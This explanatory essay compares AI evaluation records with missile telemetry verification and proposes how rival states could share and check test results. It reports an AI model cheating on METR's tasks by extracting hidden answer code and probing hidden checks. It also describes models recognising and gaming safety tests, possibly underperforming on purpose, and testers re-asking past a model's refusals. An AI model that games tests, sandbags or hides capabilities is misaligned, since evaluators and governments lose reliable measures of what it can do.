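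AI testers have not settled on a standard record. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge."

### One test with three results

METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, often reports a model's "50 percent time horizon". This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American company OpenAI, using a set of software tasks.

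The model kept cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task prohibits. On one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another it slipped code into its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden checks on its work. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the result depended on what it did with those attempts:

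| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

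A state that received only the figure "71 hours" would not have known that 11.3 hours could equally have been reported. Given the scoring rule, it would have known which figure it had. With the result of every attempt, and with the attempts that involved cheating marked, it could have calculated all three figures. It could have seen from a list of discarded attempts that long tasks were missing.

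Even then, much would remain uncertain. Under METR's usual rule, the interval still runs from 5 to 40 hours. An attempt that succeeds by cheating also gives little evidence of whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and no scoring rule can recover that information. METR also cannot mark cheating it failed to detect. It believes the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the record should include both.

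The best rule also depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a model to write software would reasonably count cheating as failure, but a government worried about hacking might care a great deal that the model can find and extract hidden source code.

### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

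The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same plain interface. The model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

The two best scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

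| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A state could honestly report any score in this table as GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. The effort setting changes the score greatly with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the other one, so a record with the effort setting but not the harness would still be close to useless.

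OpenAI had noticed the problem with its earlier model in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that harness settings affect scores.

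People misread these numbers even though ARC Prize labeled them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which makes the newer model's score almost thirteen times as high. But the 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness, or eight times as high. OpenAI also gives a Standard harness score of 13.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, so a record would have to identify the set of games as well as the harness.

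A record that listed the harness, effort setting and set of games would identify the test behind each score, but the reader would still have to decide which score to use. A common harness makes sense for a fair comparison between two countries' models. A government that wants to know what a rival's model could do against it should look at the higher score, because the rival will presumably use the best software it has. Part of that score would remain unexplained, because even ARC Prize could not see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved.

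### What the joint tests found

Ten governments and official bodies have already tried running the same AI tests together. They belong to a network set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

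In the most recent joint test, from June 2026, the Singapore and Korean institutes gave three models twelve routine office tasks and checked whether they leaked sensitive information. In one task, the model had to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of their previous meeting, without revealing that its own side was considering a lawsuit. Each institute designed six of the tasks and ran all twelve, ten times per model (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Both institutes used the same scoring criteria and the same AI model as grader, but each built its own software.

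The table gives the share of attempts in which the model did everything correctly and leaked nothing:

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

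In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other, but in the sixth they differ by 23 points. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in a hundred comparisons, so the probability of at least one in six comparisons is roughly 6 percent. The gap could therefore be due to luck, but a difference between the two sets of software seems more likely. Both institutes found that Model B leaked almost nothing on these tasks, but they disagreed about how often it did the work correctly.

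Singapore's and Korea's tests differed in several ways that might have mattered. Singapore stopped a model after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, and one step can involve several messages. In Singapore's version a simulated user talked to the model directly, while in Korea's the model had to call a tool to ask the user anything. A record that described both tests as "twelve office tasks, ten attempts each" would have been accurate but would have omitted these differences.

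Discarded attempts also affected the scores. On Korea's tasks, Model C got everything right in 65.4 percent of attempts with Singapore's software but only 50.0 percent with Korea's. Singapore had excluded eight of its 60 attempts because they hit the limit. Counting those as failures lowers its figure to 56.7 percent and removes more than half of the gap. Readers can calculate this because Baek and colleagues published the counts behind their percentages. The counts also reveal an error that readers could not have found from the percentage alone. The results give one of Model A's safety scores as 80.0 percent but also as 242 criteria met out of 284, which is 85.2 percent, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

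A larger exercise had found problems in the tests themselves. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British, European and Australian members gave two models 119 hacking puzzles and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's, probably because the second model had other settings that kept its output from becoming too varied. The report's closing advice accidentally swaps the two models, but the detailed results show which is which.

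The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The models could still have solved those puzzles in other ways, so the faults do not explain every failure. But someone who sees only the score cannot tell a failure caused by a tester's typing error from one caused by a limit in the model's ability.

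AI and human graders also disagreed in another part of the exercise. The AI graders were usually more lenient. They judged a request to move money out of stolen accounts to be harmless, while human graders recognized it as malicious. Canadian testers found that one model appeared eight points safer in Farsi than in English on tasks that involved sensitive information. After reading the transcripts, they concluded that the model was worse at using its tools in Farsi, so it often tried to follow harmful instructions but failed.

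Institutes that trust one another needed long reports to explain gaps like these. Two rivals could find the same problems with much less at stake if they began with models that both can already use, as Singapore and Korea did. New START included a modest version of this kind of trial. Its telemetry annex, published by the Department of Defense, required a government that changed its recording format but not its equipment to send a test recording, so that the other side could check that the written description was good enough.

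### What a state would leave out

The missile treaties could let states keep data from reentry vehicles secret with little harm to estimates of throw-weight, which relied on data from the rest of the missile. An AI transcript can't be divided this way, because the steps that prove a model can break into a network are also steps someone else could follow to do it.

Even friendly governments have reason to withhold some information from each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American AI safety institutes should share some kinds of information with their network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

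Hazardous content is the most obvious material to withhold. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain detailed questions about how to do so, with correct answers, and a test of a model's safeguards may include the prompts that defeated them. ISED recommends that testers instead describe how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps add some invented examples. It would allow testers to share more with trusted bodies, including governments, after careful vetting. A rival government is hard to classify under this scheme because it is responsible for its own country's safety but might also want the weapon.

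If a record leaves out the questions, the reader has to trust the tester about how hard they were. The label "virology, expert level" could describe a hundred textbook questions or a hundred questions about laboratory skills that nobody writes down. A high score on the textbook questions would be much less alarming than the same score on the laboratory questions.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret because public questions can end up in the data that developers use to train later models. A high score may then show only that the answers were in the training data. A rival could also train on the questions deliberately before its own next test. Missile data did not have this problem, because reading the other side's tapes did not make a builder's own missile fly farther. Even releasing a small sample of questions is risky, since ISED warns that developers can use released questions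 to generate many similar ones.

If the questions stay secret, the reader cannot find mistakes like the misnamed file or judge whether the test covers what its title suggests. A state could hand over questions once it had stopped using them, but by then the model that answered them might also be out of date.

The third category is company secrets. The US and Soviet governments controlled their own missile data, but private companies build many of the leading AI models and have their own reasons for secrecy. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

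A company might resist handing over transcripts even if they contained nothing dangerous, because a competitor with enough of them could use them to train its own model. It would probably want to remove the private reasoning and the harness code first. Without the reasoning, the recipient would find it harder to spot cheating, or to tell a model that did not know what to do from one that had the right idea but a broken tool. Without the code, the recipient could not run the same test on another model. But a company can name its harness and list the settings without publishing any code, and that would have been enough to distinguish the two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

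### An invented record

Suppose State A tells State B that one of its models scored 60 percent on a test of breaking into practice computer networks. From the score alone, State B can't tell whether the model could get into almost any network if it had enough time or only the easy ones.

The complete record shows that the test had 100 practice networks, with one attempt at each and a limit of two hours. Ten networks crashed, and State A left those attempts out. The model succeeded on 54 of the other 90, which gives 60 percent. But the transcripts show that in nine of those 54, it found the answer in a file the testers had left behind by mistake. If those nine count as failures, the score is 45 out of 90, or 50 percent. If the crashes also count as failures, it is 45 out of 100, or 45 percent.

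State A classed 50 of the 90 networks as easy and 40 as hard. The model broke into 41 of the easy ones without cheating, but only 4 of the hard ones. State B's analysts read the transcripts of the other 36 hard attempts and found that in 12 of them the model was still making progress when time ran out. If it had finished all 12, its success rate on hard networks would have been 40 percent instead of 10. This may be the most important fact in the record for State B, which could not have learned it from the scores alone.

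Suppose State A removes the transcripts, network designs and harness code from the record because together they amount to a manual for breaking into networks. It leaves in the settings, the scoring rule, the counts and its reasons for excluding attempts.

| What State B wants to know | Score alone | Complete record | Sensitive parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by State A's rule | 60% | 60% | 60% |
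| Score without cheating | Unknown | 50% | 50%, if State A found all the cheating |
| Score if crashes also count as failures | Unknown | 45% | 45%, with the same condition |
| Success on easy and hard networks | Unknown | 82% and 10% | 82% and 10%, by State A's idea of "hard" |
| Hard attempts cut off while progressing | Unknown | 12 | Unknown |

The shortened record is still far better than the score alone. State B can redo most of the arithmetic, although it has to trust State A's labels. If State A's testers had missed five more cases of cheating, the true score without cheating would be 40 out of 90, about 44 percent, and State B could not tell this from the record.

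State A could fill the last row by adding the number of attempts that were still progressing at the time limit. This number would reveal nothing about how to attack a network, but it would show State B that the model might do much better with more time, which State A may prefer to keep secret.

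## How one state could check another's AI results

Under START, each government could compare the telemetry tapes it received with the signals its own antennas had picked up, and the treaty banned encrypting or jamming those signals. An AI test runs inside a data center, which may be running thousands of other jobs, and broadcasts nothing. There would be no signal for a similar ban to protect, and a state that received a test record would have no copy of its own to compare it with.

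In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Their examples include the treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. By their account, the two missiles looked identical from the outside, so experts developed equipment to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can do this for an AI model. Researchers are trying to work out what models can do from their internal numbers, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

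Without an outside check, a state has to trust its rival's reports. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem under the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on self-reporting and had no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program.

### Testing the other side's model

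Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test these "open-weight" models without asking permission. This is like a missile builder giving its rival a missile to fly as often as it likes.

American and British government testers regularly do this with Chinese models. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which is part of NIST, tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. The table compares some of its scores with those of Opus 4.6, one of the American models DeepSeek's results had matched:

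| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public tasks | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% |

The disagreement came mostly from the choice of tests, and DeepSeek's figures may have been accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's declared score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests in the table, on which V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6. A state could therefore declare only accurate scores and still give a misleading picture. CAISI says it chose its own tests in advance so that it could not pick them by their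 results.

To combine the scores, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where each extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. That 199-point gap means about three times the odds, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. A single score is a simplification, though. V4 Pro was slightly better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and clearly worse at hacking, and a government worried about hacking would care much more about the second result.

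The Decoder's news article *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed CAISI's conclusion because an independent index showed the gap between American and Chinese models holding fairly steady, not widening as CAISI had found. The article added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI has also not published the PortBench tasks, so DeepSeek cannot check that result and has to trust the government that produced it.

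A rerun also involves many small decisions that can change the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai specifying the answer format. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, so a tester who didn't know about it might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating its results.

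The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the model did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had reached the same result with different tests. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, so AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months. Agreement between two institutes using different tests is better evidence than either result alone, although a Chinese official might not regard institutes from two close allies as independent. These estimates also go out of date quickly. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

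Testers can learn less about a model before its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few hacking tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one set of 41 tasks, ExploitBench. This left them more uncertain about Kimi K3 than about the other models they assessed.

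Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. CAISI's report of July 8 had listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark. Neither publication explains the 2.6-point difference, which is about a third of the 8-point gap between the two models.

Testing a model through its developer's public service has other drawbacks. The developer can see the tasks and could quietly switch to a different version of the model. The developers of leading American models also add filters that block some requests about hacking and biology. CAISI turned these filters off to measure what the American models could do, but a Chinese institute using the public versions would be measuring the filters too.

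AISI says the most capable models it has tested have consistently been closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. The United States can therefore check Chinese developers' claims in a way that China can't check claims about the best American models. Russia complained of a similar imbalance in the New START talks.

Countries with less computing power may not be able to check AI results themselves. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and that a configuration published by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, requires 64 or more AI chips to run them. A large government can afford that, but a small one would probably have to rely on another country's results.

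### Repeating part of a test under supervision

For a closed model, the nearest substitute is to repeat part of the test while the other state's experts watch. Suppose State A declares that its model solves 60 percent of a large pool of hacking tasks. State B's experts visit one of State A's data centers and watch the model attempt 50 fresh tasks from the same pool, using a harness that both states have approved. The model solves 22, or 44 percent.

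Some of this difference could be luck, because 50 tasks are only a sample. The standard error measures how far a sample's score typically falls from the score on the whole pool:

standard error = √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

The gap of 16 points is about 2.3 standard errors. If the model could solve 60 percent of the pool, there would be less than a 2 percent chance of it solving 22 or fewer problems out of 50. So the difference between the declared result and the rerun is probably real.

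That calculation treats the 60 percent as exact. If State A had measured it on 100 tasks, the declared score would have its own standard error of about 5 points. The combined standard error would be about 8.6 points, and the gap would shrink to 1.9 standard errors. State B would still have reason to be suspicious, but it should find out how many tasks State A used before making an accusation.

Even a real difference would not prove that State A lied. It may have used a better harness in the original test, or its engineers may have spent weeks getting the best out of the model. The model may also have seen some of the original tasks in training. State B could ask for more runs to narrow down the cause:

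| Further supervised run | If the score is near 60% | If the score is near 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, approved harness | The original tasks were easier, or the model had seen them | The tasks alone do not explain the gap |
| Fresh tasks, State A's harness and settings | The harness or elicitation explains the gap | The harness and elicitation alone do not explain the gap |
| Original tasks, State A's harness and settings | State A's result was genuine under its own conditions | State A's declaration was probably false or mistaken |

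Each of these runs would have its own standard error. With 50 tasks, a score of 52 percent would fit either column equally well.

The rerun also can't detect small exaggerations. With 50 tasks, a gap must be about 14 points to equal two standard errors. A 5-point gap would meet that threshold only with about 380 tasks, and good tasks take a lot of work to write.

The two states would have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept, which is partly a political question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a government's judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce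 a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

State B would probably also want to give little notice, so that State A had little time to prepare a different model. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the government cannot refuse. But states do not always accept such intrusion. The United States rejected one proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about companies' proprietary information, and AI developers would have similar objections.

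### Sealing the record first

State A could still cheat in the rerun by loading a different model, but a cryptographic hash function can make this harder. It turns a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint, that changes if even one character of the file changes. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint, so State A could hand over the fingerprint of its model's weights when it declares the score. Before the rerun, State B would check that the loaded weights have the same fingerprint, though it would need a computer it trusts to do this.

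State A could seal its test record in the same way, by sending State B a separate fingerprint for each of, say, 100 attempts. State B would choose ten attempts to read in full only after it had received all the fingerprints. If State A altered the record of an attempt after learning State B's choice, the record would no longer match its fingerprint.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system of this kind for tracking warheads. Each government sends the other sealed entries over a warhead's life, and can later ask to see the contents of some of the entries it received. The system combines an American and a Russian hash function, so it remains secure as long as either one does. The designers were part of a team that demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

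Suppose State A had falsified 15 of its 100 attempts. A random sample of ten would include at least one falsified attempt about 82 percent of the time, but State B would also have to recognize it as false. A forged missile recording had to match a flight that the other side could see, while a transcript of a hacking attempt has to match only the practice network described in the same record.

Perry's system can also prove that a sealed entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing the entry's contents. State A could use a similar proof to show that it had marked 60 of the 100 attempts as successes, but not that the marks were correct.

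Any system like this depends on states entering accurate data. Perry argues that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead databases, because a government with false records might lose track of a weapon, and satellites or intercepted signals might expose a discrepancy. These reasons are much weaker for AI tests. A developer could keep the true results for its own engineers and seal a false set for the other state without risking the loss of anything dangerous.

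State A could mislead State B using only genuine transcripts, by running the whole test ten times and sealing only the record it liked best. If the model had a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt, the lowest of ten scores on 100 tasks would typically be around 52 or 53 percent. State A could promise in advance to run the test once, but State B would have trouble detecting extra runs.

### Evidence of computing use

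Data centers are large and need a lot of electricity, so states can find many of them from outside. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Operators would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint body would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence.

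This could help with large training runs, but tests use far less computing power. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so ten attempts would cost about $460. Nobody outside a large data center could distinguish so little activity from everything else running there.

Computing records would be more useful for finding undeclared models, which rerunning a declared model can't reveal. Nuclear inspections once had a similar weakness. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an early inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened it after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

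Baker argues that, with enough preparation, states could build monitoring into AI chips and reduce the problems of verification to ones that governments have managed with nuclear weapons. He gives the example of a rule that would stop the training of a large model once its hacking ability reached a certain level on an objective test. Chip records could help show whether training had stopped, but someone would still have to run the test to find out whether the model had reached that level.

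Chip records would also reveal more than whether a state was complying. Daley notes that even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages could indicate how reliable a country's computing is. A state that feared this would provide less data. The other side would then be less certain and ask for more access, making the first state even more cautious.

The amount of computing used in training is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more time to reason about each problem, without any new training run for monitors to detect.

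### Why a score is a minimum

SALT II limited the number of warheads a missile could carry to the largest number it had released in tests. A similar limit would make little sense for an AI model, because although a model that solves a task without cheating can do that task, one that fails might still succeed with a better attempt.

In the Kimi K3 tests, for example, UK AISI and CAISI let the model try the simulated network attack ten times. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack once. If its true success rate was 10 percent, a team with time for only one attempt would have had a 90 percent chance of seeing it fail. Even ten attempts leave the rate uncertain, because one success in ten is consistent with anything from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

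AISI acknowledges that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Someone with the weights can go further and train a model to stop refusing.

Performance can also rise after the test without any change to the weights. A developer might improve the model's harness by adding a tool for searching code or a better way of keeping notes during long tasks. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of games by changing two settings. A missile with a stronger engine would need new test flights, which a rival could watch, but a developer could upgrade an AI system's harness overnight without outsiders knowing.

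State B should treat State A's score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability only after ruling out cheating and tasks the model had seen in training.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reported in September 2025 that models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, on models from three Chinese companies. In a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

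This problem is probably worse for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of whether it can solve a puzzle. But a model that held back would also score misleadingly low on puzzles, and a formal rerun with standard tasks might be especially easy to recognize as a test.

### Repeated tests, margins and access

States can make up for some of these weaknesses by retesting the same model whenever better tools appear. State B can do this at any time if the model's weights are open, but if the model is closed, it needs State A's permission each time unless the agreement guarantees reruns in advance. New START's telemetry exchange depended on a new decision every year, and it stopped when Russia refused to meet.

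State B could also leave a safety margin. Suppose it would be alarmed by a model that could solve 60 percent of the hacking pool. It expects better tools to add 15 points over the next year, and it allows another 14 points, or two standard errors, for sampling error in a 50-task test. It would then have to act at a score of 31 percent. Many models with that score might never become dangerous, and State A would object to restrictions on them. Testing on 500 tasks would reduce the allowance for sampling error to about 4 points and raise the threshold to 41 percent, but the 15 points for better tools would still be a guess.

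Evaluators with more access could measure some of what they would otherwise have to guess. If State A let them turn off the model's filters, they could see its unfiltered output. If they could read its private reasoning, they might notice references to a possible test. They could also train the model further on similar tasks to see how much it improved. But each of these methods would reveal something to State B about how State A builds its models. Daley suggests that states should test monitoring methods beforehand to find out what information they leak, and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept.

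State A might prefer to have its own engineers do this work while State B's experts watch. Its engineers know the model best, so they could probably get better performance from it than a foreign team with only a few days. However, they would have little reason to try if a high score would lead to restrictions.

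## What states would exchange AI performance data for

A state's engineers might try much harder to get a high score if the state wanted to impress its rival than if the score would lead to restrictions. The quality of the data therefore depends partly on what the two states have agreed to do with it.

The missile treaties used performance data alongside weapon counts, never in place of them. SALT II, START and New START all limited numbers of weapons, and telemetry helped to show what a counted missile could do.

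### What to count alongside the scores

By 1991 the Soviet Union had deployed 288 SS-25 missiles, each with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg. Together they accounted for 288 metric tons, or 8 percent of the 3,600 that START allowed. To check the 288-ton figure, an American analyst needed both the number of missiles and the throw-weight of each. A 5 percent error in throw-weight would have changed the total about as much as miscounting by 14 missiles.

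A rival can't work out from a model's test score how many copies of the model a state can run, just as it can't work out from one missile's throw-weight how many missiles the state has. Suppose State A's model breaks into 40 percent of a set of practice networks, State B's breaks into 60 percent, and each attempt takes two hours. State B has the better model, but if State A can run 10,000 copies at once and State B only 1,000, State A will succeed about 4,000 times in two hours and State B about 600 times.

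Running more copies can also make up for a low success rate. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed. AISI estimates that a similar attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 50 attempts at that price would cost about $2,300. A real company might notice the first few failures and block the rest, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

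For some AI abilities, the number of copies hardly matters. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would be a serious threat even if only one copy existed. No single SS-25 missile could have upset the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some AI results would therefore be more informative on their own than a missile's throw-weight was.

If two states wanted a count as well, they could choose among several things:

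| What to count | How a rival could check it | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Compare declared inventories with sales and production | Smuggled chips, and how efficiently a state uses the rest |
| Data centers | Look for large buildings and power supplies | What the computers are doing, and capacity rented abroad |
| Large training runs | Inspect operators' records of chip use | Improvements made after training |
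| Running copies of a model | Rely almost entirely on the operator's records | Any copy the operator leaves out |

Chips are probably the best candidate, because they are physical objects and no model can run without them. But a chip doesn't support a fixed number of copies of a model. If State A's engineers found a way to run their model on half as many chips, State A could run twice as many copies with the same chips.

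A state can also use chips in another country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. An inventory of the chips inside China would leave out those overseas chips.

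Beijing would have another reason to be wary of a chip count, because Washington could use the figures to judge how well its export controls were working. The two governments have so far kept those controls out of their AI talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the September talks excluded them, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

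### Three invented clauses

States could use AI test results to verify a limit, to decide when agreed precautions should begin, or simply to avoid being surprised. These invented clauses show what each purpose would require:

| Purpose | Nearest precedent | Possible clause | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a limit | START's throw-weight limit | Neither state will allow the release of a model that can solve more than 50 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks | A list of all advanced models, complete test records for each, and supervised reruns |
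| Trigger precautions | START's rule for counting reentry vehicles on new missiles | When a model solves 30 percent of the set, its government will tell the other within 14 days and keep the weights in secured data centers | Regular test results, their settings, and evidence of the precautions |
| Reduce surprise | New START's telemetry exchange | Every six months, each state will hand over the test records of one model it chooses and one the other state chooses from a declared list | The list and the records of the chosen models |

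### A limit on what models can do

Under the first clause, the two states would probably argue about harnesses. Suppose State A tests a model, gets 44 percent and allows its release. State B tests the same model in a harness with better tools and gets 58 percent. State B accuses State A of breaking the agreement, and State A replies that the extra 14 points came from State B's harness.

The phrase "can solve" in the clause seems to mean the best performance anyone could get. On that reading, State A could never prove compliance, because someone might later build a better harness. The states could instead define the limit by the score on one agreed harness. Both sides could reproduce that result, but it would become less relevant as outside tools improved. A model could stay under the limit while becoming much more dangerous in use.

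START partly avoided a similar problem by calculating the load a new missile could carry. Nobody can calculate a model's capabilities from its design, so an AI limit would have to depend on tests.

A mistake would also be harder to reverse with AI than with missiles. A government that exceeded START's limit on total throw-weight could remove some missiles. But once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall every copy, so finding out a month later that the model was over the limit would not help much.

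A limit on hacking ability would also reduce companies' sales, because models that are good at finding software faults are useful to people who want to fix them. Governments would face pressure to set the limit high or interpret it loosely.

Such a limit currently has little political support. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

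### A score that triggers precautions

Under START, if a new type of missile released more reentry vehicles in a single test, the number counted for every missile of that type rose without new negotiations between the two governments. An AI agreement could similarly use a test result to trigger precautions.

Precautions would burden the company less than a ban on release. The company could keep developing the model and sell access to it, and it would already have reason to protect the weights, since competitors or criminals might want to steal them. A false alarm would lead to some unnecessary security, so the states could set a low threshold for requiring precautions, to allow for weak harnesses and small samples. The same threshold for a ban would block many harmless models.

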